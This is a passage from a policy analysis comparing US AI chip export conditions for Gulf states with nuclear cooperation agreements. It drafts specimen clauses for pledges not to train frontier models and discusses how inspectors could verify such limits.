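Outside analysts mostly proposed other conditions. Lawfare recommended that the United States allow continued access to chips only if Gulf countries limited their investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and that it ask Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud providers. The Emirati government's online services platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. None of these conditions would restrict what a host could train.

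### The March 2026 draft and its condition against clustering

In March 2026 the Commerce Department was considering a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the draft, reported for Reuters that its conditions grew with the size of the order.

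| Size of installation or order | Condition under discussion | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | To avoid needing a licence: monitoring by the exporter, and software that stops the buyer linking the chips into a cluster | Security, and how the buyer may combine chips |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government | Depends on what the government promises |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by American export control officials | Security and use, depending on what officials check |
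| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees | Investment or security |

The software condition comes close to limiting an activity, because a large training run needs many chips working together. Under the earlier assumptions, 999 Blackwell Ultra chips would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. A buyer with 35 such installations could finish in 17 days by linking them efficiently. Software that prevented the link would have turned a limit on installation size into a limit on training speed, without requiring anyone to determine the model's purpose.

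The connections between centrifuges are a fairly close parallel to the links between computing clusters, and limits on either can be worked around in a similar way. A centrifuge operator can feed the product through an unchanged cascade again, and the owner of a small cluster can run it for longer instead of linking it to others.

Even so, the condition was much weaker than a ban on training. It was attached to an exemption, so a buyer who disliked it could apply for a licence instead. It would also have done little to limit inference, because separate copies of a model don't need to be linked. An installation of 999 chips could run nearly 17,000 copies of the 300-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, and 35 unlinked installations could run about as many as the full cluster. The software would also have had to detect links between chips. Chips in different buildings can exchange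 training updates over an ordinary network connection, and a monitoring program may find little to distinguish those updates from other traffic.

The government assurances are harder to classify because a government could make different kinds of promises, such as keeping chips out of China, guarding its data centres or forgoing frontier training. According to the document that Alper and Nellis saw, the administration had already required assurances from Saudi Arabia before the country could buy advanced chips. The content of those assurances is not public.

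Saif Khan, a former national security official now at IFP, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent chips from being diverted to China. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report. An official called any discussions of it preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The clustering condition therefore never took effect, and there is no record of whether buyers would have accepted it or whether the software would have worked.

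### Licence-free chips for the Emirates since July 2026

Four months later the United States gave up much of its control over chip exports to the Emirates. The new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July and lets three groups of recipients there import advanced AI chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies;
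- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, including state-owned corporations that are not on the list and government contractors. The rule does not cap the number of chips or add limits on what recipients may compute. Older American controls on dangerous end uses and users still apply, although the rule lifted some of them for the Emirates, such as restrictions on goods for missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

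The approved government agencies include the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. A Section 123 agreement would rule out military use, but here the United States named the Emirati military as a customer. One of its stated reasons was that the change would better equip the Emirati defence establishment to support American interests. The two governments have close military ties and made this choice deliberately. As a result, the largest compute deal so far lacks even a promise of peaceful use, which nuclear cooperation included from the start.

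The main condition on G42 and Core42 concerns ownership. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. American ownership would give the US government more oversight, but it would not change which models G42 could train on its chips.

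Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS says it will weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of complying with export rules. Officials could consider planned workloads under those criteria, but the rule does not require applicants to describe them.

Leber and colleagues point out that the security conditions on earlier shipments came from export licences, so they don't apply to new shipments that need no licence. Limits on remote access by Chinese customers also came from those licences. In July, therefore, an Emirati data centre could in principle have bought chips without a licence and rented them to a company in Shanghai.

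### The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers

An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 closed much of that gap. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already issued guidance that called for licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies. The new rule extends the requirement to chips that such companies only rent.

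An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The July approvals do not override this type of control, so the Emirates' favoured companies have to comply too.

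"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 200 Blackwell Ultra chips, or fewer than three racks. On the earlier assumptions, 200 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so a frontier developer would want far more than the threshold. The threshold is also low enough to affect companies that mainly run models, since 200 chips could serve about 3,300 copies of the 300-billion-weight model.

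The rule also addresses obvious ways to avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that rented 100 chips in each of five linked sites would exceed it. The rule also covers changes of use, so if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, it must get a licence itself. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get one. The public can comment until 19 January, and the threshold could still change.

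This mostly restricts who may use the chips. A Chinese carmaker developing steering software needs a licence once it rents enough of them, while an Emirati or German company can train a model of any size in the same building. The type of computation matters only in the exemption for commercial recommender systems. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it could also approve some workloads and refuse others.

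The rule's second part requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions, a lower status under the export rules and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments a reason to supervise local data centres, even though they have signed no agreement.

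### The San Francisco Declaration and the Qatar deal

On 15 November 2026, the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Israel, the Emirates and Qatar. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the declaration as a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure in AI supply chains are sensitive and need protection. The declaration proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

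The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and energy that began in December 2025. Qatar and the Emirates were its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. India joined later, just over a year after the Diffusion Rule put it in the restricted middle group. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as members, and reports criticism that the initiative is unfocused and non-binding.

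The declaration emphasizes protecting technology, which fits best with conditions on security and on who gets access. A working group on policy frameworks could eventually discuss limits on training or on military workloads, but the group is non-binding, so members could ignore its recommendations.

The Commerce Department's deal with Qatar the same month is more concrete because it covers actual chip exports, but no limit on what Qatar may train, host or run appears to be public.

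### Has any host accepted a limit on what it may compute?

No host is publicly known to have done so. Sorting the conditions by what they restrict leaves the last column almost empty.

| Deal or rule | Who may own or use the chips | Where they may go | How the buyer secures them | What the buyer invests | What anyone may compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, 2024 | G42 sold Chinese holdings beforehand | None known | Assurances, text unpublished | None; Microsoft invested in G42 | None known |
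| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Extra access for approved operators | National allowances; 75 and 7 percent limits | Standards for approved sites | None | Fine-tuning of controlled models |
| UAE and Saudi deals, May 2025 | In the UAE, 20 percent for G42 and the rest for American companies | Data centres in the Gulf | Unpublished | Money for the United States | None known |
| G42 and Humain authorisations, November 2025 | The two named companies | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting terms, unpublished | Reported pressure over Emirati pledges | None known |
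| Commerce draft, March 2026 (withdrawn) | Unclear; government assurances for larger orders | Licences for nearly all exports | Monitoring and official visits | American data centres, for the largest orders | Software against clustering, which comes close |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Listed recipients; G42 to become American | Licence-free for those recipients in the UAE | No new terms for AI chips | None | No new limit |
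| Interim rule, November 2026 | Licence to serve Chinese and other embargoed customers above 12 million TPP | Licences for five more countries | Checks on customers | None | Exemption for recommender systems |
| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Not known | Qatar | Not known | Not known | None known |

American officials wrote every entry in the last column, as well as the May 2025 guidance on the purpose of training. None of these is a promise by a host. Washington was worried about chips reaching China and wanted investment, so its officials asked who the customers were and asked for money. Neither concern gave them much reason to ask a friendly government to stop training models.

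A limit could exist in an unpublished text, since the 2024 assurances, the detailed terms of the May 2025 deals and the security conditions of November 2025 are not public. Secret limits are now least likely to matter in the Emirates, where the approved recipients can buy new chips without accepting any licence conditions. The Saudi assurances are more likely to contain a limit that matters, because a government gave them and Saudi Arabia has not received the Emirates' exemption. In nuclear cooperation, by contrast, anyone can read in a Section 123 agreement whether the partner has given up enrichment.

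## What a host country could pledge to forgo

The closest models for a host country's pledge to limit its own computing come from nuclear cooperation, where partners' commitments vary widely. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment outright, while Vietnam only stated an intention not to enrich. South Korea must seek consent before enriching, and Saudi Arabia has agreed to a study that could lead to an enrichment plant on its soil.

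### The Emirati renunciation of 2009

American and Emirati officials signed a first version of their nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009, then reopened it mainly to add a ban on enrichment. Article 7 of the final text, which appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), bars the UAE from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" and from doing anything there "for, or relating to," enriching or reprocessing nuclear material.

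If the Emirates materially violates Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, demand back what it supplied and any fissile material made with it, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. If the violation was not deliberate and the Emirates can correct it, the United States must try to allow reasonable time to do so. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban continues after that as long as usable American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country.

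Article 7 forbids a French-built enrichment plant as much as an American one, but only the United States has a right under the agreement to respond to a violation. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that critics said the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France, which is right about enforcement but not about scope.

The Emirates had already decided against domestic enrichment before it made a binding promise to forgo it. A 2008 government policy paper renounced enrichment in favour of long-term fuel contracts, and Article 7 made that policy binding. The earlier decision probably made the promise much easier to obtain, and it helps explain why few other countries have followed. Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

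### Vietnam's stated intention and South Korea's route to consent

Vietnam renounces enrichment only in the preamble to its agreement, which has been in force since October 2014. Kerr and Nikitin describe the passage as a political commitment, in which Vietnam says it intends to rely on international markets for nuclear fuel instead of acquiring sensitive technologies. A preamble is not legally binding. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* notes that Vietnam's legal obligation not to enrich covers only material it receives under the agreement.

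A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that this was enough because Vietnam had neither the intent nor the capability to pursue such work. Bargaining power probably mattered too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Vietnam Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Vietnam already had nuclear agreements with six other countries, including Russia, China and France. Failing to reach one with the United States would probably have made little difference to its plans.

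South Korea wanted more than Vietnam did. It had long pressed for advance consent to enrich and reprocess American material, and the 2015 agreement gave it "pathways" to a later decision. Nuclear Engineering International's *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights* explains that South Korea may enrich to less than 20 percent if both governments agree in writing through a joint high-level commission. The Congressional Research Service (2015) quotes the State Department describing the consent rights as "reciprocal", though in practice only South Korea has to ask for consent.

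The route produced no result for ten years. President Trump dropped American opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, and the two governments have been negotiating the scope of a programme that would not use American technology. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) found in July that policymakers in Washington were still hesitant and the outcome was still uncertain.

### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

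Under the Saudi text, a two-year "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study" begins once the agreement takes effect. After the study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the documents sent to Congress, reports that a plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent. A further joint study could lead to enrichment to 20 percent. On the earlier figures, enriching to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and enriching to 20 percent takes 90 percent.

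None of this obliges the United States to supply the technology. Menton thinks the study may only postpone the dispute, since it seems unlikely to find a commercial case soon. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the same point about Saudi Arabia: "They don't even have a nuclear reactor yet."

Some important terms may be in the two confidential side letters that the administration sent Congress with the agreement. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study goes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could build its own or turn to another supplier after ten years. If that is accurate, the public text omits the point at which American influence over Saudi enrichment would largely end.

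The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement had not entered into force by 3 December 2026 but probably would later that month, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. To block it, Congress would have to pass a resolution with enough votes to override a presidential veto. President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. The incoming Congress could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

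### The reported "black box" plant

According to press reports, the United States might build and run the enrichment plant if the study supports enrichment. The plant would be in Saudi Arabia, but Saudi staff would have no direct access to the centrifuges. The case for this arrangement is that an operator can refuse to make weapons material, while inspectors can only report what the plant is doing. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* likewise argues that an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would need control as well as monitoring.

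The association doubts that a black box would keep the centrifuge technology secret. Knowledge of it could leak during the joint study, when the Saudi nuclear regulator asks how the plant works, or through Saudi Arabia's required disclosures to the IAEA. The Saudi government could also seize the plant if relations broke down, and a regional war could endanger it. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, in a black box or otherwise, so these worries can't be tested against an American precedent.

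The Foreign Policy Research Institute raises the practical objection that American industry is in no position to deliver an enrichment plant. The main plant operating in the United States belongs to the European company Urenco and uses European centrifuges.

### The same pledges in compute terms

Each of these arrangements has a rough equivalent for AI chips.

| Nuclear form | Compute equivalent | What remains open after signing |
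|---|---|---|
| Renunciation (UAE) | No training of frontier models | How the definition of "frontier" changes |
| Statement of intent (Vietnam) | A declared plan to use imported models | Everything; the host may change its mind |
| Consent under a level cap (South Korea) | Free training up to a limit, then approval for each larger run, up to an absolute ceiling | Each large run |
| Study, then rising levels (Saudi Arabia) | A low limit now, and a higher one after a joint review | Whether and when the limit rises |
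| Supplier-run plant (reported for Saudi Arabia) | Data centres on host soil that the supplier's companies operate | What the host may ask the operator to run |

A host gives up very little by making a statement of intent, which makes the statement appealing but also weak. It would suit a country with no AI developers of its own, for the reason the State Department gave about Vietnam. It would not reassure anyone about a country that already has a large cluster and a team that trains models, because that country could change its plans and finish a training run within weeks.

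If the supplier had to consent to each training run, the threshold for requiring consent would need to be high enough to keep the number of requests manageable. The 35,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 40 hours, so its owner could in principle ask for permission 220 times a year. A threshold of 10^26 operations would reduce that maximum to about 22. South Korea could wait ten years for an answer because it was buying fuel in the meantime, but after a two-year wait a developer would be training an obsolete model on ageing chips. A compute deal would therefore need a deadline for the supplier's answer and a rule about what happens if the supplier misses it.

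The host may also doubt the supplier's motives. In the Emirati agreement, the United States promises that it "will not seek to gain any commercial or economic advantage from withholding consent". A similar promise would be harder to believe in AI, because the host's developer may be competing with the supplier's companies, and a refusal on security grounds would look much the same as one meant to protect American sales.

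The Saudi sequence suits AI better in one respect, because it assumes that the parties will revisit the level. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an unchanged limit would be 36 times looser by the end of the two-year study. The parties to a compute pledge would need to review the limit every few months, and the host would have to accept that it might fall.

A cap on cluster size avoids the problem of defining training, but also limits ordinary use of AI. The calculation behind the six-month breakout time allowed only about 3,200 chips. That number might suit a small country buying its first data centre, but the Gulf deals already far exceed it.

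The Emirati text also lets the Emirates send used American-supplied fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing, an option that the usual description of the gold standard leaves out. Any separated plutonium can come back only with further American agreement. A host could similarly pay to have a large model trained in the supplier's country, on the host's own language and data, then run it at home while the supplier holds the keys. The host would get a national model without a frontier training site, but it would have to send its data abroad, which some governments would find as hard to accept as the ban itself.

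### Supplier-run data centres as black boxes

Supplier-run sites are the closest of these forms to current practice, since American companies were to receive four-fifths of the chips planned for the Emirates. Some objections to the Saudi plant apply to these sites more strongly than others do.

In a data centre, leaks of the model weights and training methods matter more than leaks about the hardware. Centrifuge designs are closely guarded secrets, whereas anyone can look up how Nvidia's chips work, and many companies buy them. Local engineers who keep the cluster running could learn something about the training methods and take that knowledge to another employer.

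Regulators could also weaken the seal around the model weights. A host that lets a foreign company process its hospital records will want its own officials to check how the company handles them. That demand is reasonable, and similar to the Saudi nuclear regulator asking how the enrichment plant works. Negotiators could let officials inspect the data going in and out without giving them access to the weights.

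A government that seized an enrichment plant would gain the means to make weapons material, but one that seized a data centre would gain only the chips if the supplier kept the encryption keys abroad. The supplier could reduce the risk of seized chips being used by choosing ones that stop working without regular authorisation from abroad, but another country could then switch off the host's data centre at any time.

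### A specimen clause

A renunciation modelled on the Emirati text might read as follows.

A host country could pledge not to train a frontier model in its territory, or carry out any activity there for or relating to such training. A frontier model would be one trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, including those used to train any earlier model on which it is based. If the host materially violated this pledge, the supplier could stop cooperating, require the return of supplied chips at fair market value, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice.

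The clause reads clearly enough, but ordinary cases cause trouble for it.

If a hospital in the host country downloads an open-weight model that a foreign developer trained with 2×10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on medical notes using 2×10^21, the hospital would count as having trained a frontier model, because paragraph 2 includes the original training. It is less clear whether the host has broken its promise. Article 7 binds the Emirates as a state, which works for enrichment because a company could hardly build a civil plant without the government's involvement. Hospitals and universities, however, fine-tune models without asking anyone. If the host is responsible for them, one department's project could give the supplier the right to reclaim every chip in the country. The rule about accidental violations would help, but the hospital would have to know how much compute the original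 developer used, which developers do not always publish.

The phrase "relating to" is more of a problem in an AI pledge than in the nuclear text. Research on centrifuges has few purposes besides enrichment, so a host that accepts a broad ban on it gives up little else. But a ban on work relating to frontier model training could cover cleaning Arabic text for a foreign laboratory or teaching a university course on machine learning.

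The clause would also restrict foreign tenants. If an American company trained a model with 3×10^26 operations at its data centre in Abu Dhabi, the clause would forbid it because the training takes place in the host's territory. The supplier presumably does not want that, since its own companies are the main tenants. It could exempt American companies, but G42, the host's leading AI company, is due to become American-owned under the July 2026 rule, so the exemption could release it from the host's own pledge. It would be better to exempt a list of named companies, on the condition that the host gets no readable copy of the weights.

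The clause covers a training run split over two sites in the host country, because it counts the operations for the whole model. If one site is abroad, the words "relating to" still cover the host's share. But an Emirati company could rent a cluster in another country, train the whole model there, and send the weights home in minutes. The clause would not forbid this, because none of the training would happen in the host's territory. Article 7 has the same territorial limit, but it matters less for enrichment because uranium enriched abroad has to be shipped home, and another government can stop the shipment. The Emirati agreement's article on safeguards has better wording, which also covers activities carried out under the country's control anywhere.

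A revised version would be longer and less absolute:

> 1. The Host shall not train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or permit any person under its jurisdiction to do so, in its territory or under its control anywhere.
> 2. Operations that others used to train a published model do not count towards this limit, but the Host shall not add more than 2.5×10^25 operations to such a model.
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a company listed in the Annex, provided that neither the Host nor any person under its control obtains a readable copy of the resulting weights.
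> 4. The Parties shall review both limits every six months.

The pledge now leaves the hospital unaffected, allows the American tenant to train models, and covers the rented cluster abroad. The limit in paragraph 2 is based on the Diffusion Rule's allowance for fine-tuning, which is a quarter of the operations used to train a model at the threshold. A host can therefore start with a strong open-weight model and improve it considerably without breaking the pledge. The Emirati enrichment ban has no equivalent gap, because enriched uranium is not publicly available as open-weight models are.

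The remedy in paragraph 3 of the first version, which the revised clause would keep, is also weaker than it looks because it recovers the chips but not the model trained on them. A host that breaks the pledge could finish its run in 17 days, copy the weights and return the chips for their market price. Refusing to pay after a deliberate breach would make the remedy a stronger deterrent. Even so, the host might reasonably doubt that the threat was serious, because many of the chips would be in data centres belonging to American companies, which would lose business if the supplier closed them.

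### What would make a host accept?

The Emirates gave up enrichment, and in return the United States must try to do whatever is "necessary and feasible" to keep the country's fuel supply reliable, though it does not guarantee delivery. A more concrete term requires the two governments to consider the country's inability to make its own fuel when they decide how much it may hold. That inability is a reason to allow it a larger reserve.

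Access to frontier models is harder to guarantee than a supply of nuclear fuel. A utility can store several years' fuel and buy it from several countries. Few companies offer the strongest models, and a company that controls access to its model can cut it off at once. The supplier's government doesn't own those models, so it could promise to permit sales but could not easily promise that a company would make them.

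Negotiators could still write a useful guarantee. One version would be parity, meaning that customers in the host country could use any model as soon as customers in the supplier's country could, at comparable prices. Parity would not need a compute threshold, because the standard changes with the market. It would not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use. The deal could also allow service to be cut off only for a proven breach of the pledge.

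The equivalent of a fuel reserve would be an encrypted copy of the weights that the host could use in an emergency. A third country trusted by both governments might hold the decryption key and release it if the supplier stopped the service without good cause. This would give the host nearly as much security as a fuel stockpile. But the supplier could lose control of its best model because of the third country's judgement about a political dispute, and American developers might well refuse to accept that risk.

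A nuclear host also has a legal right that an AI host lacks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The Emirati agreement states that it does not affect that right, and it calls the Emirates' decision to forgo enrichment "voluntary". The Emirates could therefore present the ban as a choice about how to use a right it still held. Saudi Arabia, which has the same right, refused the gold standard through more than a decade of negotiations.

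No treaty gives countries a right to train AI models. Claims to AI sovereignty rest on the general idea that a state may develop its own industry and control its own data. A compute pledge is therefore legally simpler, because it does not have to be reconciled with a treaty right, but it may be harder to defend at home. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them in exchange for promises of peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the nuclear-armed states. A host that gave up frontier training would instead be renouncing a civil industry that its supplier continued to pursue.

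### What Gulf developers have already trained

The Emirates had no enrichment programme to abandon in 2009, but it has spent years building the AI industry that a pledge would limit. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8×10^24 operations, assuming six operations per weight for each token. The institute's Falcon-H1, from 2025, has 34 billion weights and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which gives nearly the same total.

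Both models fall below a limit of 10^25, and so well below one of 10^26. The 35,000-chip cluster could repeat either run in about 15 hours. A pledge at either level would therefore not have ruled out anything in the Emirates' published record. It would rule out the next step, a training run above the limit, which G42 could attempt with the chips authorised in November 2025.

The Emirates has also shown that a country can do respectable work without frontier training. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built by further training Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The revised clause would still allow this kind of work, but an American supplier might be uneasy with the result, because a host that cannot train its own base models has more reason to rely on Chinese ones.

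Saudi Arabia's state-backed developers have concentrated on Arabic models such as ALLaM. A language model for a particular country does not need to be at the frontier, so a pledge not to train frontier models could still allow this work. Such a pledge would be harder to reconcile with a government's ambition to be a leading AI power, and the Gulf officials who expected to train frontier models on American chips seem to have had that ambition.

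### The case for exchanging chips for restraint

Supporters of such bargains usually start with the point that suppliers have something valuable to offer. Cullen O'Keefe's essay "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civil nuclear technology. O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use their control of the chip supply to stop others from undercutting these rules.

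This is a fairer bargain than the specimen clause, because the suppliers would restrain themselves too. It is also more demanding, because the American government would have to bind its own developers before asking a host to do the same. In the nuclear case, the United States asked the Emirates to give up enrichment while it kept its own enrichment plants.

Nuclear history offers some evidence that the offer of access can persuade countries to accept limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Obama administration officials said the prospect of an agreement had encouraged Vietnam to strengthen its non-proliferation policies. The officials were defending their own agreement, so their account warrants some caution. The Emirati case is better evidence that a binding ban is possible, though the government there already favoured one.

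Even an imperfect pledge would have some value, although detecting violations is a separate problem. The pledge would give other governments an agreed limit to cite, and a host that exceeded it could no longer call its project routine. At present, an Emirati company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would break no public promise.

### Inequality, rival suppliers and ageing caps

The strongest political objection is that a pledge would make a temporary lead permanent. Countries that already train frontier models would continue, and those that had agreed not to would become long-term customers. The nuclear record suggests that hosts watch one another closely. The United States promised the Emirates terms no less favourable than those for any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Saudi Arabia's agreement takes effect, the Emirates can ask for details and for talks about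 amending their own. The promise does not oblige the United States to agree, but refusing would be awkward.

A compute host would want the same protection, so one generous deal could loosen the terms of many others. The licence-free treatment of the Emirates since July 2026 may already have had that effect. Saudi Arabia and Qatar seem unlikely to accept less now, and the Emirates seems unlikely to give up its freedom without getting something in return. The expiry of G42's approval in April 2027 is one of Washington's few remaining chances to ask for concessions.

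Analysts disagree about how much rival suppliers matter. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks Saudi Arabia would be more likely to turn to Russia or China if it wanted enrichment soon. The Arms Control Association and Menton are more doubtful, because neither country has shown much interest in selling the technology. Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, and the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have non-binding guidelines that discourage enrichment exports. The evidence favours the sceptics, since Saudi Arabia has had nuclear dealings with Russia and China without getting an enrichment plant.

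AI suppliers have no such shared guidelines, and a Chinese company has no obvious reason to discourage a customer from training large models. But low production limits what China can supply. On the earlier estimates, American companies made at least 13 times as many AI chips as Chinese companies did in 2025. A Gulf state that refused American terms could download Chinese models immediately but would struggle to buy enough Chinese chips for a very large cluster. An American supplier therefore has more bargaining power over training than over the use of finished models, and it will lose some of that power as Chinese production grows.

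A fixed training limit becomes less restrictive over the years, which is a problem in a long agreement. Either party to the Emirati agreement can ask for a review, but both must consent to any change. Under similar terms, a host would have good reason to refuse a lower limit. A supplier could avoid this by offering approvals that expire after a year or two and making a new limit a condition of renewal. But the host would then lack the lasting assurance of access that was supposed to make the pledge worth giving.

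## Checking a pledge not to train or host frontier models

A supplier that renews its approvals only if the host has kept to a training limit needs a way to check compliance. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades, and its methods are a good guide to what a compute deal would require.

### What nuclear inspectors do

A country under IAEA safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and inspectors check those accounts by measuring the material. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras in tamper-evident housings record what moves. Inspectors also wipe surfaces inside enrichment plants and send the dust to a laboratory, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can expose a plant whose operators claimed to make only reactor fuel.

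Two targets determine how thorough the checks have to be. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The *timeliness goal* is how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing. It is one month for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which would take longer to turn into a weapon.

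Measuring material at declared sites does not reveal a secret plant elsewhere. According to Baker, the IAEA looks for undeclared sites using its own limited information and tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share. It investigates suspect sites much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to some non-nuclear buildings. Baker found no known major failure under that stronger system, although few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation under it.

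### A hidden run on 5 percent of a cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI agreements in a similar way. Inspectors would need to confirm that declared jobs are what the operator says they are, that those jobs account for all the computing at known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

Accounting for all the computing at a known site is difficult. Suppose a host declares a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, and then secretly uses 5,000 of the chips for one training run. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the breakout calculation, each chip performs 2×10^15 useful operations a second, so 5,000 chips perform 10^19. The run would reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or about four months, while the other 95,000 chips continued to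 serve customers.

The limit of 10^26 operations also implies a significant quantity for computing. One chip would need about 1,600 years to reach it, so the quantity is about 1,600 chip-years. A 100,000-chip cluster supplies more than 60 times that much every year, so inspectors would have to account for its use to within about 1.6 percent. Large plutonium plants present the same difficulty. If a plant separated 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors could measure its output to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

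Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a share *f* of all the chips has done forbidden work, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes none of those is (1 − f)^n.

| Chips used covertly, out of 100,000 | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Chips to examine for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 days | 1 |
| 10,000 | 58 days | 29 |
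| 5,000 | 116 days | 59 |
| 1,600 | 1 year | about 185 |
| 500 | 3.2 years | about 600 |

Inspections every three months would be too infrequent. If the host started its 5,000-chip run the day after an inspection, the run would be 79 percent finished by the next one, and the supplier would have 25 days to respond before it ended. With monthly inspections, the run would be at most 26 percent finished by the next visit. But a host that used the whole cluster would finish the run in six days, so inspectors would also need equipment that monitors the site continuously.

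Even frequent visits would reveal little without good records, because computation leaves no physical residue. A chip that has just finished a training run looks the same as one that has spent four months answering customers' questions. The last column of the table therefore assumes that inspectors have a trustworthy record of what each chip has done, which they cannot yet rely on having.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips log their training activity, and much later work on checking training runs builds on that proposal. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, software built into each chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute its hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips and test whether they fit the training runs the operator declared. Nobody has yet built a version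 that is both secure and efficient, so inspectors have to use other methods for now.

| Method | What it observes | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Serial numbers, reply times | Where known chips are | Inspections now; remote location in about a year |
| Imagery and electricity records | Buildings, cooling, power use | That a large site exists | Usable now above about 10 megawatts |
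| Power sensors and chip counters | Electrical activity, memory use | Whether a chip is probably training | Tests on single chips and small servers |
| Recomputing logged work | Logs, weights and inputs | That a declared job ran as described | Works in tests for inference; training needs research |
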